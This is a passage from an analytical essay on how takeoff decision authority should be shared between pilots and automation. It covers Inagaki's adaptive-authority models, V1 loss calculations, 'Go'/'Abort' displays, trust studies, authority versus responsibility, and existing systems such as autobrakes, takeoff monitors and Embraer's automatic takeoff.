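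Confusion about who is in charge could easily cancel the 0.08 improvement from adapting. At middle speed, confusion that turns a prompt stop into a late one adds 18 units, so one such case in every 230 alerts would cancel the improvement. A different mixture of alerts would change that figure, but even if every alert resembled the third row, confusion in about one alert in 60 would cancel the benefit.

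In the model, it is safer to set a fixed boundary too early than too late. Giving the computer a decision that the pilot would have made better worsens the result by at most 0.31 units in the low- and middle-speed rows, while the opposite mistake worsens it by 3.35. This conclusion assumes that the computer stops promptly when it should. An early boundary also gives the computer more decisions in which the pilot may know something that the sensors do not detect.

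The speed at which the computer's authority changes could be calculated before each takeoff, as V1 is. V1 varies with the weight, the runway and the weather, but stays fixed once the takeoff begins. The computer's boundary would also stay fixed during the roll. It would be based on the expected acceleration and the runway available, and shown to the crew next to V1. This would account for differences that dispatchers and pilots can know in advance, but not for the reliability of an alert that hasn't sounded yet.

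Such an arrangement would also fit a condition Inagaki proposes for automatic action, that the operator has approved it beforehand. A crew can meaningfully approve a rule like "the computer decides from three seconds before V1", but would find it harder to approve a boundary that depends on sensor readings nobody has seen yet.

### When the computer's rule becomes Go

At V1, the computer's rule for an engine failure changes from stopping to continuing. If the aircraft is accelerating at 4 knots per second, a one-knot error in the measured airspeed shifts this change by a quarter of a second. Wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing have very unequal consequences at this point, so the computer should allow for the airspeed error.

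Suppose the chance that the aircraft has already passed V1 is q. Using the near-V1 losses, stopping has an expected loss of 5 + 495q. If 90% of alerts are true, continuing has an expected loss of 45, so the computer should stop only if q is below about 8%. It should therefore switch to Go slightly before the indicated V1, for the same reason that a crew might agree to continue if they are still unsure 5 knots before V1. If the loss from continuing with a failed engine is no greater than the loss from a prompt stop, the computer should switch even earlier.

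Once the computer has begun the first stopping action, it must also complete the stop, even if the speed then passes V1. If it begins to stop at 147 knots, the aircraft will usually exceed V1 for a moment before the brakes and the loss of thrust slow it down. The certification rule that Code7700 reproduces allows for this by including the distance needed to reach "the highest speed reached during the rejected takeoff". A program that rechecked the speed several times a second could read 149 knots and restore the thrust, the kind of reversal that happened at Columbia.

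When an alert sounds too late for anyone to stop, Inagaki's model gives the computer authority to continue the takeoff. The pilot does worse in the model because they may not realise that it is too late to stop. If the computer only leaves the thrust on, a pilot who makes that mistake can still pull the thrust levers back, so the computer has to restrict what the pilot can do.

Inagaki and Sheridan consider a similar problem in which a driver is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. Here the computer detects an action the driver should not take, whereas in the braking example it looked for a missing one. It first checks what the driver is trying to do, then whether the traffic makes that safe. It can give a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so the driver has to push harder to continue, or ignore the steering input for a while. Inagaki and Sheridan call the stiff wheel "soft protection"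 and the ignored input "hard protection".

On an aircraft, soft protection could make the thrust levers harder to pull back after V1 if an engine alert had sounded. The resistance might make a pilot acting from habit or surprise reconsider, but a pilot who was sure the aircraft could not fly could still stop. Hard protection would prevent more mistaken stops, but also the few necessary ones.

The jammed elevator at Ypsilanti is the obvious test. In *Exception to the Rule*, Lacagnina (2019) also considers the captain right to have stopped. No engine alert had sounded, so protection triggered by an engine alert would have left his thrust levers free. But if an engine alert, true or false, sounds on an aircraft that also cannot fly, hard protection would prevent the crew from stopping, whereas soft protection would require some effort and perhaps delay them by a fraction of a second.

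## Would a clearer cockpit message be enough?

A stiffened thrust lever and an automatic stop both take some control away from the pilot. The main alternative is to leave the pilot in charge and improve the alert. If pilots nearly always decided correctly with a better alert, nobody would need to work out when authority passes between the pilot and the computer, or what happens when they disagree.

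### From a description to an instruction

When a sensor detects an engine failure, an airliner with electronic displays shows the message "Engine failure". Inagaki points out that the pilot still has to interpret this message, because it means stop before V1 and continue after V1. If V1 is 148 knots, the message means opposite actions at 147 and 149 knots. Inagaki thinks pilots sometimes misinterpret it, and he proposes a display that reads "Go" or "Abort" instead. The computer would compare the speed with V1, but the pilot would still choose whether to follow the instruction, which would put the system at level 4 on Sheridan's scale.

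Some cockpit warnings already tell pilots what to do. Inagaki (2001), in *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, gives the example of the ground proximity warning system, which calls out "Terrain, terrain" and then "Pull up". The collision-avoidance system calls "Climb, climb, climb". But these instructions come earlier relative to the danger than an instruction to reject a takeoff would. In a 2005 lecture, Inagaki said the collision-avoidance instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and the more urgent ground warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact.

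"Go" and "Abort" messages save the pilot from comparing the aircraft's speed with V1, but a broken sensor can trigger a false "Abort" just as it could trigger the "Engine failure" message it replaces. The false "Abort" is also harder to check, because the pilot no longer knows which part of the aircraft has supposedly failed.

A pilot who promptly obeys every "Abort" message has the same expected loss as a computer that stops on every alert, so the earlier comparisons between pilot and computer apply here too. The message helps most when alerts are reliable and pilots would otherwise hesitate. With a poor detector, it could do harm, because pilots might obey it when they would otherwise have sensed that the engine was fine.

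In 2001 Inagaki compared what pilots should do when they can't tell whether a warning is true. He concluded that they should obey a doubtful "Pull up", since an unnecessary climb costs only money, while continuing to descend may end in a crash. He found no clear answer for a doubtful collision-avoidance instruction, because leaving the assigned route in crowded airspace has its own dangers. For a doubtful "Engine failure" message, he favoured distrusting it and continuing the takeoff. A crew that applied the same advice to the new display would also continue after an "Abort" message it doubted, so the new wording would help only with alerts the crew believed.

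### Keeping the cockpit quiet

Designers can also help the pilot by withholding a message. Inagaki traces the idea partly to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which engineers concluded that it is sometimes better to suppress certain alarms. In his example, a fire bell stays silent until after V1, and the master warning lights, which alert pilots to urgent faults, stay off too.

The designer has already decided that the crew should continue, and the crew doesn't get the information it would need to disagree. The same is true of the minor warnings that most modern aircraft hold back at high speed.

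Suppressing alerts works for faults that should never cause a high-speed stop. An engine failure before V1 should cause one, so designers can't suppress that alert for the whole takeoff roll. Pilots can also feel a failure even when the alert is suppressed, and the captain at Fukuoka reacted to what he felt. A silent display would have given him no reason to doubt his senses, but a "Go" message might have.

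He might also have ignored a clear message, as the captain at Columbia did when her first officer said "go". On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after their collision-avoidance systems had instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb. Inagaki recounts that both crews descended. The crew told to climb had a clear instruction and more time than a takeoff allows.

### Two experiments in 1999

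Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested the proposed wording with the human in charge of the decision. When an engine failed, a display of "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than the conventional "Engine Failure" caution. The abstract gives no figures and omits the number of participants, whether any were pilots, what simulator the experimenters used and how they measured effectiveness.

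The same three researchers reported an experiment that year in *Automation and human interface for takeoff safety*, a paper for an aviation psychology symposium. According to Inagaki's one-sentence summary in his 2003 chapter, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when people and automation traded authority.

That is the most direct evidence against relying on a clearer message, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. The summary has no figures either, so it is consistent with a display that closed a tenth of the gap or one that closed nine-tenths. The difference matters because trading authority has drawbacks of its own. In the worked example near V1, trading lost its advantage over a pilot who continues when unsure once about 1.5% of handovers failed. If a new display removed most of the pilot's errors, trading would lose its advantage at an even lower failure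 rate.

In Inagaki's account of a takeoff simulator, nobody overran the runway once the computer could take over, which supports the same conclusion. But this account may describe the same experiment, in which case it isn't separate evidence.

### An instruction that expires

A pilot who believes an "Abort" message and wants to obey it may still act too late. Suppose V1 is 148 knots, the aircraft gains 4 knots per second, and "Abort" appears at 144 knots. A pilot who responds in half a second begins to stop at 146 knots, which is in time, but one who takes two seconds begins at 152 knots, when the correct instruction is "Go". Inagaki and colleagues call this property of a message time-fragility.

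The old Qantas simulator tests suggest that if pilots reacted to "Abort" as slowly as the Qantas pilots did to a call, a message two seconds before V1 would lead to a late stop in 35% of cases. A message four seconds before V1, at 132 knots, would still do so in 17%.

With the near-V1 losses used earlier, stopping is better than continuing only if the chance of stopping late is below about 8%. By that standard, even four seconds' notice is too little. But the limit depends heavily on the runway. If there is length to spare and the loss from a late stop is 50 units instead of 500, the limit rises to 89%. Pilots would probably also react faster to an instruction than the Qantas pilots did to a call that left them to work out what to do.

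The designer therefore shouldn't switch the message from "Abort" to "Go" at V1 itself. It should switch when a pilot who has just read it could no longer act in time. "Abort" would appear only while

v + At < V1

where v is the present speed, A is the acceleration and t is the time the pilot needs. With t at two seconds, the message in the example would change to "Go" at 140 knots.

The better message therefore leaves unused the last 1.9 seconds in which a computer could still begin a stop. This matters only if continuing with a failed engine is dangerous enough to justify automatic braking during that time. Otherwise, "Go" is the right instruction.

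"Go" does not have this weakness, because after V1 it remains the right response to an engine failure alert for the rest of the run, as long as the aircraft can fly. The case for replacing "Engine failure" with "Go" after V1 is therefore stronger than the case for replacing it with "Abort" before V1.

Changing the message also creates a problem. A pilot may read "Abort", start to reach for the thrust levers and then read "Go". If the pilot has not yet moved the levers, continuing is easy. If the stop has begun, the new message could lead to the kind of reversal that happened at Columbia, so the display would have to keep showing "Abort" once the pilot had taken the first stopping action. Inagaki and colleagues also argue that time-fragility may affect people's trust in the automation and their self-confidence. A pilot who sees the instruction change could reasonably blame either the display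 or their own slow reaction.

### Showing how much time is left

As a remedy, they proposed and tested a display that makes the time-fragility visible. The abstract doesn't describe the display's appearance or the test results. Such a display has to show both the current instruction and how long it will stay valid, perhaps with a bar beside "Abort" that shrinks to nothing at the cut-off.

NASA had already built something similar, a takeoff performance monitoring system that measured how the aircraft was accelerating. According to the journalist David Learmount, NASA's Langley research centre took on the work after an Air Florida Boeing 737 crashed at Washington in 1982. The aircraft's engines were producing less power than the instruments indicated, so a message triggered by engine readings could have missed the problem.

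The display was a drawing of the runway with a symbol for the aircraft moving along it. In FlightGlobal's description, a blue circle marked where the aircraft should reach the speed for raising the nose, and a yellow cross marked where it was predicted to reach that speed. If the two moved apart, the aircraft was not accelerating as planned. While the aircraft symbol was between two brown bars, the crew could stop without an overrun, whatever else the display showed.

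It also marked where the aircraft would come to rest if the crew stopped at once. Flags showed the state of each engine, and another flag recommended continuing or rejecting the takeoff, much like "Go" or "Abort". In *Simulator evaluation of a display for a Takeoff Performance Monitoring System*, 32 experienced pilots tried the display in Langley's Boeing 737 simulator and rated it satisfactory to good. Their ratings show that they liked it, which is weaker evidence than a count of their correct decisions.

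The blue and yellow marks would have helped the crew at Melbourne. The takeoff calculation understated the Emirates A340's weight by 100 tonnes, so the aircraft must have accelerated at least a quarter more slowly than predicted. The marks would have separated early in the roll, while the crew could still stop or add thrust.

On a long runway, the brown bars would show that the aircraft could still stop some way past V1. That would help a captain whose aircraft won't fly, but it might also encourage other crews to stop after V1 when they should continue. Treating V1 as a limit on every runway, as the FAA guide advises, avoids that temptation.

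Engineers at Cranfield in England took the more cautious course and wanted their monitor to be "informative, not executive". As Learmount describes it, the monitor adds a bar beside the airspeed scale to show small shortfalls in acceleration. The bar disappears at V1, so it can't prompt anyone to stop after that.

All these displays compete for the pilots' visual attention. The pilot flying looks mostly outside during the roll, so the other pilot is likely to read an instrument message first and call it out, which takes up some of the time before V1. A spoken "Abort" would reach both pilots at once, but the airline would still have to specify whether it was an order. Where only the captain may reject a takeoff, a first officer who heard it while flying would have to choose between obeying the alert and waiting for the captain.

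### Would airline crews gain as much?

Airline pilots practise engine failures around V1 in the simulator, so they should need less help than a novice working out what "Engine failure" means. If the participants in the 1999 experiments were not pilots, the new wording probably helps less in an airliner than it did in the laboratory.

Surprise, by contrast, could strengthen the argument for letting a computer act. People who take part in an experiment on engine failures expect engines to fail, whereas most airline pilots will never reject a takeoff above 120 knots. If pilots reacted more slowly on a real flight, "Abort" would expire more often. A simulator overrun also puts nobody in danger, and fear on a real flight may change how readily a pilot obeys an instruction to continue.

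Tests with more realistic equipment provide some support for displays. In *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off*, Bove and Andersen (2002) tested a prototype meant to improve pilots' judgement of acceleration and deceleration. They used a full-flight simulator, the type airlines use for training, and concluded that the prototype had "promising potential" to make takeoffs safer. NASA flew its system in a research aircraft, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Test of Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Indicates Successful Use* (1994) describes. Learmount reported that NASA and the Dutch laboratory NLR had each shown that their monitors improved pilots' decisions. All of these systems only advised the pilots, so the tests don't show whether trading authority would have worked better.

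NASA and NLR then shelved their programmes because regulators, manufacturers and airlines showed little interest. A display limited to engine failures may be hard to sell partly because it addresses a rare mistake. Van Es's accident figures imply that engine trouble led to roughly ten mistaken late rejections from 1994 to 2008, and a "Go" message would not have prevented all of them. A computer that took over only after engine failure alerts could have prevented at most the same ten or so.

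## Can a computer hold authority while the captain is responsible?

The captain still makes the decision if a computer only displays "Go" or "Abort", but not if the computer brakes the aircraft itself. The captain is responsible in both cases. US rules make the pilot in command legally responsible for the outcome of a flight, however much automation is in use. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said at a conference that a human can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, 2026).

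Human-centred automation keeps authority and responsibility together in one person, but Inagaki's proposal separates them for the last few seconds before V1.

### The case for human command

Inagaki and Sheridan cite David Woods (1989) and Charles Billings (1997) for the reasoning behind the principle. People are responsible for the safety of the systems they run, so they should be in command of them. The argument is partly about fairness, since a captain who will be blamed for an overrun should have the power to prevent it. It is also practical, because a captain who can overrule the automation can correct it when it is wrong.

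Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, set out the approach for NASA. He credited ground proximity warnings with a sharp fall, beginning in 1975, in accidents where crews flew fully controllable aircraft into the ground. But those devices only warn the pilots, and he saw a new class of accident arising from the way crews and automation worked together. In some of these accidents the automation failed, while in others, such as that of an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore, it worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. More reliable equipment would not prevent the second kind. The attributes he wanted in aircraft automation included accountability, subordination and predictability.

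Designers also cannot foresee every situation, which Inagaki gives as the main reason why people still work alongside automation.

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reports that equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of major incidents where pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. For over 45% of those, no checklist or procedure existed, so in about a quarter of these incidents pilots dealt with a malfunction without written instructions. Pritchett adds that something technical goes wrong on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually handle it quietly.

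These figures are good evidence for keeping pilots in command of a flight as a whole. They are less relevant to the last two seconds before V1, when a pilot has no time to improvise. The captain at Ypsilanti did save an aircraft from a failure that nobody had foreseen, but a computer with authority only over engine failures would not necessarily have stopped him.

### Authority without the time to use it

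William Rouse objected in 1988, in a passage Inagaki quotes, that an aid must sometimes act without being asked because overloaded people have little attention left for requesting help.

Human-centred automation gives full authority to a pilot who is still unsure about an engine one second before V1, but the pilot cannot use it. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that after an accident, people may hold an operator responsible just for having had all the authority, even if nobody could have acted in the time available. They doubt that such blame is wise. It is therefore unfair to blame a captain for failing to make a decision that took longer than the time available, just as it is unfair to blame one for a decision the computer made.

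Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, reached much the same conclusion as in his 1993 analysis of plants: insisting on human control in every case is unwise. Although the title refers to responsibility, in Pritchett's terms he was allocating authority between human and computer. A probability model can show which of them is more likely to act correctly, but not who should answer for the result.

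Some automatic actions hardly conflict with the captain's responsibility. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground proximity warning and began to climb, but they had left the speedbrakes extended and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki suggests that a system that retracted the speedbrakes automatically could have prevented the accident, since pilots would almost never want speedbrakes and maximum thrust together. Such a system would help the pilots carry out a choice they had already made. A computer that rejects a takeoff makes the choice itself, so it needs some other justification.

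### Can a captain approve the decision in advance?

Inagaki's answer is to require the crew to approve the computer's action before takeoff. This deals with Rouse's objection, because the captain gives the instruction while there is still time to think.

Whether the captain also keeps the responsibility depends on how much choice the captain had in approving the system. If the captain knows what the computer will do, has some idea of how often its alerts are false and may switch it off for a particular takeoff, perhaps because the runway is wet and a hard stop looks risky, then the captain has made a decision and can reasonably answer for it. If the airline requires the system on every flight and the captain knows little about how it works, the approval is a formality, and the captain has accepted the blame for a decision made by the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline.

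Pritchett's account of delegation includes the power to revoke it. A captain could withdraw approval at the gate or at 60 knots, but not in the tenth of a second that a computer needs to begin a stop, so the delegation is irrevocable in practice for the last part of the roll. Airlines already accept something similar when they let a first officer order a stop. But the first officer can explain the decision afterwards, and the airline can retrain or dismiss a first officer who decides badly. If a computer decided badly, investigators would have to question the people who designed, certified and bought it.

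Advance approval therefore keeps the captain responsible for accepting the rule and for checking that the computer has the right V1. It is much harder to see how that approval makes the captain responsible for a software fault or a false alert that nobody could have detected from the cockpit. A law that holds the captain answerable for all of these keeps legal responsibility with one person, even though that person has lost much of the control over the outcome.

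Neogi and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. They warn that the responsible agent then has the extra task of monitoring the other. Their example is an electric aircraft that changes automatically to a hover mode as it slows down, so its pilot may have to keep checking the displays to stay safe. A captain who has handed over the Go/No Go decision would similarly want to know whether the computer was working and whether it had taken charge yet. Checking near V1 would add work at the worst time and leave no time to correct a problem, so the useful checks have to come before the roll begins.

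How heavy this burden is depends partly on how well people monitor. Pritchett, citing a 1951 report, says they are poor at it. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report Paul Fitts edited that year calls people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. The distinction helps here because a takeoff roll is short and keeps both pilots busy, so they are less likely to lose attention than someone watching an autopilot for hours.

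US certification rules are another obstacle. They require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. According to Neogi and colleagues, the rules implicitly treat the aircraft as a tool of the pilots who are responsible for it. A computer that ignored the thrust levers would fit badly with that assumption, though a manufacturer could argue that allowing no intervention is appropriate near V1.

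Pritchett also led one of the three research teams whose work the NASA paper reviews, so the two sources are not independent. The teams studied delivery drones and vertical-takeoff aircraft, not airliners on a runway.

### The argument from driving, step by step

Inagaki and Sheridan tried to show mathematically that a machine should sometimes take authority without being asked. They first divide a person's possible actions into those the situation requires, permits or rules out. A computer may need to help when the person hasn't taken a required action or is starting one that is ruled out. The earlier braking and lane-change examples illustrate these two cases.

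In the braking example, the computer intervenes only if it classifies the traffic as unsafe and detects no braking by the driver. The table extends the earlier illustrative calculation to cases where the driver needs no help.

| True situation | Result | With a warning | With automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not braking | Accident prevented | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 78% | 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% |
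| Unsafe, driver already braking | Unnecessary intervention | 0.99 × 0.01 = 1% | 1% |
| Safe, driver not braking | False intervention | 0.01 × 0.99 = 1% | 1% |

The advantage of automatic braking in the first row follows almost directly from assuming that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them and that drivers sometimes ignore warnings. The second row matters little because cars can easily detect a foot on the brake, and a driver already braking will at most feel the car slow a bit harder than expected.

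The third row shows where automatic braking can do harm, but the probabilities alone do not show how much. Suppose that for every unsafe occasion there are 1,000 safe ones on which the computer could make a mistake. Replacing the warning with automatic braking would then prevent about 0.2 more accidents but cause about 10 false brakings. The change is worthwhile only if an accident is more than about 50 times as bad as a false braking. That seems likely for a serious collision, but the conclusion depends on how often each situation arises and how bad each mistake is, and the formulas include neither.

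For the lane change, the computer has to infer the driver's intention, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Suppose it recognises 90% of intended lane changes and judges the traffic correctly 99% of the time, and that drivers give up the manoeuvre 80% of the time when warned and 90% of the time when the steering wheel stiffens. Under these assumptions, the warning prevents 71% of the accidents, the stiffer wheel (soft protection) prevents 80%, and ignoring the driver's steering (hard protection) prevents 89%.

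All three methods interfere with safe lane changes equally often. A warning only annoys the driver, and a driver can push through a stiff wheel, but hard protection prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan expect such mistakes to be hard to eliminate. Engineers usually prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, and no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk.

They conclude that preventing these accidents requires letting the machine initiate a transfer of authority. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the idea that a human must always be in control, and quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

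### From the car to the runway

A warning works only if a person responds in time, while automatic action doesn't depend on that response. This difference matters more when there is less time to respond, so this part of the argument applies directly to takeoff.

Other parts apply less well to pilots. A driver who fails to brake has usually missed something, but a pilot who leaves the thrust on may have correctly dismissed a false alert. Inagaki also stresses that designers can assume thorough, continual training for airline pilots but not for private drivers. Pilots would therefore probably respond to more than 80% of warnings if they have time, which would reduce the computer's advantage.

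In driving-simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action. The computer made no mistakes. Drivers accepted automatic braking well, but they did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

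In Inagaki's model, computer authority is unconditionally better only when it is too late to stop. The computer then helps by preventing a mistaken rejection, which means overriding what the captain wants to do. If pilots react as the drivers did, they will object most to computer authority where the mathematical case for it is strongest. The drivers' computer was also never wrong, which no airline can promise.

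Inagaki and Sheridan's remedy is to let the human take authority back, which favours soft protection over hard protection for the thrust levers too.

### Would pilots trust it?

Experiments on trust in this kind of automation, including the heating-plant study described earlier, used simulated process control, not flight. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) asked participants to rate their trust in a system that could change its own level of automation and make decisions when time was short. The abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects.

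Trust was high when the automation was reliable and low when it was not. The researchers fitted a model in which trust adjusts gradually to events. Trust fell after the automation made an error, but also when participants disagreed with the automation and it was right. When the automation took safety actions without allowing anyone to intervene, trust held steady if the automation was completely reliable. If it was highly but not entirely reliable, participants tended to trust it less. Itoh and colleagues concluded that people need to understand the situation to accept such a system.

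A takeoff computer would belong in the "highly but not entirely reliable" group. Even with the best detector in the earlier table, 9% of alerts would be false. Pilots would also sometimes disagree with the computer when it was right, because they would judge by the feel of the aircraft while it used the engine readings.

In 2000, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh published another paper on adaptive automation, trust and self-confidence in managing time-critical faults. Inagaki cites it as an application of adaptive automation to process control, so it does not provide the missing evidence from pilots.

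In the experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a model based on operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. Those operators could choose when to use the automation. A pilot near V1 would not have that choice, so trust would instead affect things such as whether the captain approves the system before takeoff and whether either pilot resists it when it acts.

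High-speed rejections are so rare that pilots would learn little from experience about how far to trust the computer. They would form their opinion of it in the simulator, and if the computer never made a mistake there, they would probably come to trust it too much.

### Surprise and overreliance

Automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect. According to Inagaki, it can happen because designers misjudged how people would use the system, because operators do not understand the automation's goal, or because the operators and the automation have different information about the situation.

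A setting can look right to the crew and still make the aircraft do something they did not intend. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a mode that set the descent rate to 3,300 feet per minute. At 160 knots, the intended descent would have been about 930 feet per minute. The aircraft descended much faster than the crew realised and hit a mountain.

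Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Inagaki describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in its right outer engine at 41,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot lowered the left wing to counteract the swing while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he did not regain control until 9,500 feet. He had the authority to take over, but he did not know how much the autopilot had been compensating. A pilot who takes over from a computer halfway through a rejected takeoff could face the same problem with much less time to recover.

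People and computers can reduce surprises by exchanging information about their plans. In 1986 research that Inagaki reviews, Revesman and Greenstein found that explicit dialogue gave people a better understanding than having the computer predict their actions, but could add to their workload. This dialogue can take place in the briefing before takeoff. During the roll, there is time for little more than the spoken announcement that accompanies an automatic action at level 6.5.

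Overreliance is the opposite problem, in which people expect the automation to act and it does not. Inagaki reports an experiment in which 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently. In the first three of 17 trials, they had to notice for themselves when the car ahead braked too hard for the system. In the next seven, they got an alert each time. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked hard without an alert, and the students, who had come to rely on the alerts, responded significantly late.

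Billings saw the same pattern in takeoff accidents at Detroit and Dallas. In both, the crew had not set up the aircraft properly for takeoff and apparently missed the check, and the automatic device that should have warned them failed. Manufacturers had installed such devices as a backup to the crew's own checks, but after years of dependable service, crews were treating them as the main protection.

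Pilots are probably less likely to rely too much on a computer that acts only in an emergency. Japan's transport ministry at first allowed automatic emergency braking in cars only to reduce the damage from a collision, partly because it feared that drivers would stop paying attention. A task force later concluded that drivers would have little reason to rely on the system, because they would rarely see it work, it would save them only a few seconds of effort, and they could not correct it if it failed. The same is true of a computer that decides only in the last three seconds before V1. The more likely danger is that crews and airlines will gradually put less effort into practising a decision they expect the computer to make.

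### When both have their hands on the controls

In the 1994 Nagoya accident described earlier, the pilot was trying to land while the automation was commanding a climb. Inagaki explains that the pilot pushed the nose down with the elevators while the automation raised it with the stabilizer, the larger tail surface to which the elevators are attached. The automation compensated for the pilot's push as it would for a gust of wind. The pilot pushed harder because the aircraft was not descending as he expected, and each correction prompted a stronger one from the other side until the aircraft stalled.

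The pilot at Nagoya had formal authority as the person in command and could have switched the automation off. Giving the human the final say, as human-centred automation does, is therefore not enough to prevent such conflicts. The human also has to know how to use that authority, and the automation has to recognise the human's action as a command.

On a runway, the pilot would push the thrust levers forward while the computer applied the brakes. Suppose the computer starts to stop the earlier heavy jet at its V1 of 250 feet per second, braking at 10 feet per second squared. One second later the pilot, believing the alert is false, adds enough thrust to cancel the braking and holds the speed at 240 feet per second for two seconds before giving up. The aircraft needs 480 more feet to stop, which is nearly all of the 500-foot margin in the certified distance. If the runway were only as long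 as the certified distance, a third second of conflict would send the aircraft off the end at about 39 knots.

Letting the pilot override the computer immediately is not clearly safer. If the alert is false and the pilot restores full thrust after one second of braking, the aircraft needs another second and a half to return to V1. By then it has used about 600 feet of runway, or more if the engines respond slowly. If the alert is true, the aircraft must accelerate again on reduced thrust with less runway left.

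The designer therefore has to treat the computer's two decisions differently. When the computer keeps the thrust on after V1, the captain can still overrule it by pulling hard on a stiffened lever if the aircraft will not fly. But when the computer brakes just before V1, the captain has no time to veto the stop and cannot safely overrule it once it has begun. The captain can safely refuse automatic braking only before that part of the roll begins.

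## What can aircraft already decide for themselves?

No certified airliner system appears to make the Go/No Go decision. But aircraft automate much of the work surrounding it, and some already respond to an engine failure without pilot input.

In his 2005 lecture on smart machines, Inagaki separates four things a machine can do for an operator: gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The collision-avoidance system on airliners does the first three and leaves the flying to the pilot. Sorting other systems this way shows how much of the choice each leaves to a human.

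| System | Who judges that something is wrong | Who chooses the response | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brakes for an RTO | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot closes the thrust levers, computer brakes |
| Takeoff monitoring | Computer | Pilot | Pilot |
| Automatic thrust increase | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Embraer's automatic takeoff | Pilot | Pilot | Computer raises the nose and starts the climb |
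| Ground collision avoidance on fighters | Computer | Pilot first, then computer | Whichever of them acts |

### Brakes and thrust

Many airliners have automatic brakes with a setting for rejected takeoffs, which the crew selects before the takeoff roll. If the pilot then closes the thrust levers above a set speed, the brakes come on at full pressure. The pilot can take over by pressing the pedals. An engine failure alone does not trigger the brakes, so they help only with the last of the pilot's four tasks. They work the same way whether or not the pilot was right to reject the takeoff.

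Automatic brakes save little distance compared with what the aircraft covers while the pilot decides. Suppose a pilot takes three seconds to notice a failure, judge it and close the thrust levers, and would need another half-second to reach full brake pedal pressure. At 250 feet per second, the aircraft travels 750 feet in those three seconds, and automatic brakes then save at most 125 feet.

A less familiar device, the automatic takeoff thrust control system, senses that an engine has failed and raises the thrust of the engine still running, without any order from the pilot. That is about level 7 on Sheridan's scale. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2005), a proposal for the Embraer 190 family, covered such a system.

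This computer has the authority to add thrust on its own when an engine fails during takeoff. That is much easier to accept than automatic braking because the pilot can still choose to continue or stop. If the failure is real, the extra thrust helps a pilot who continues, and a pilot who wants to stop can still close the thrust levers. If the alert is false, the aircraft briefly has more thrust than it needs, so acting on it adds almost no loss in the loss model.

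### Warnings during the roll

NASA's takeoff display recommended stopping or continuing but left the pilot to carry out the action. *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, by Balachandran and Atkins, mentions three similar aids, proposed by Srivatsan and colleagues, by Milligan and colleagues, and by Zammit-Mangion and Eshelby. All were meant to help the crew make the decision.

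Airbus offers a narrower form of the idea. Its takeoff surveillance function checks the takeoff data for inconsistencies before the roll begins. Its takeoff monitoring function then compares the aircraft's acceleration with the expected value and warns the crew if it is too low. Both are meant to catch errors like the wrong weight at Melbourne. The crew decides how to respond to a warning, so there is no automatic action to override. The pilots also make the Go/No Go decision after an engine failure.

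Brazil's National Civil Aviation Agency (ANAC) has set the same limit for machine learning. Embraer's runway overrun alerting system uses neural networks, which the company froze so that they would not keep learning in service. ANAC classifies the system as Level 1, which means it may warn the pilot but may not automatically intervene in the controls.

### Aircraft that take off by themselves

In trials that ended in 2020, Airbus showed that an aircraft could take off autonomously. No airline was using the technology by July 2024, according to Aviation for Aviators' *Embraer introduces automatic takeoff system for its E2 jets* (2024). In August 2026, Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* said no other commercial airliner yet offered automatic rotation, the raising of the nose for liftoff.

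The Embraer Auto Takeoff System (EATS) automates only part of the takeoff. Embraer announced on 30 November 2026 that ANAC had certified it for the E195-E2, a twin-engine airliner. Charpentreau (2026) explains in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* that the system starts when the pilots push the thrust levers to the takeoff position, raises the nose at the rotation speed and controls the pitch in the initial climb. The pilots keep the aircraft on the centreline, with some help from automatic rudder inputs. The patent, *Enhanced take-off system* (2022), by Carneiro, Reis and colleagues, describes an aircraft that follows a predetermined set of control parameters as it leaves the ground.

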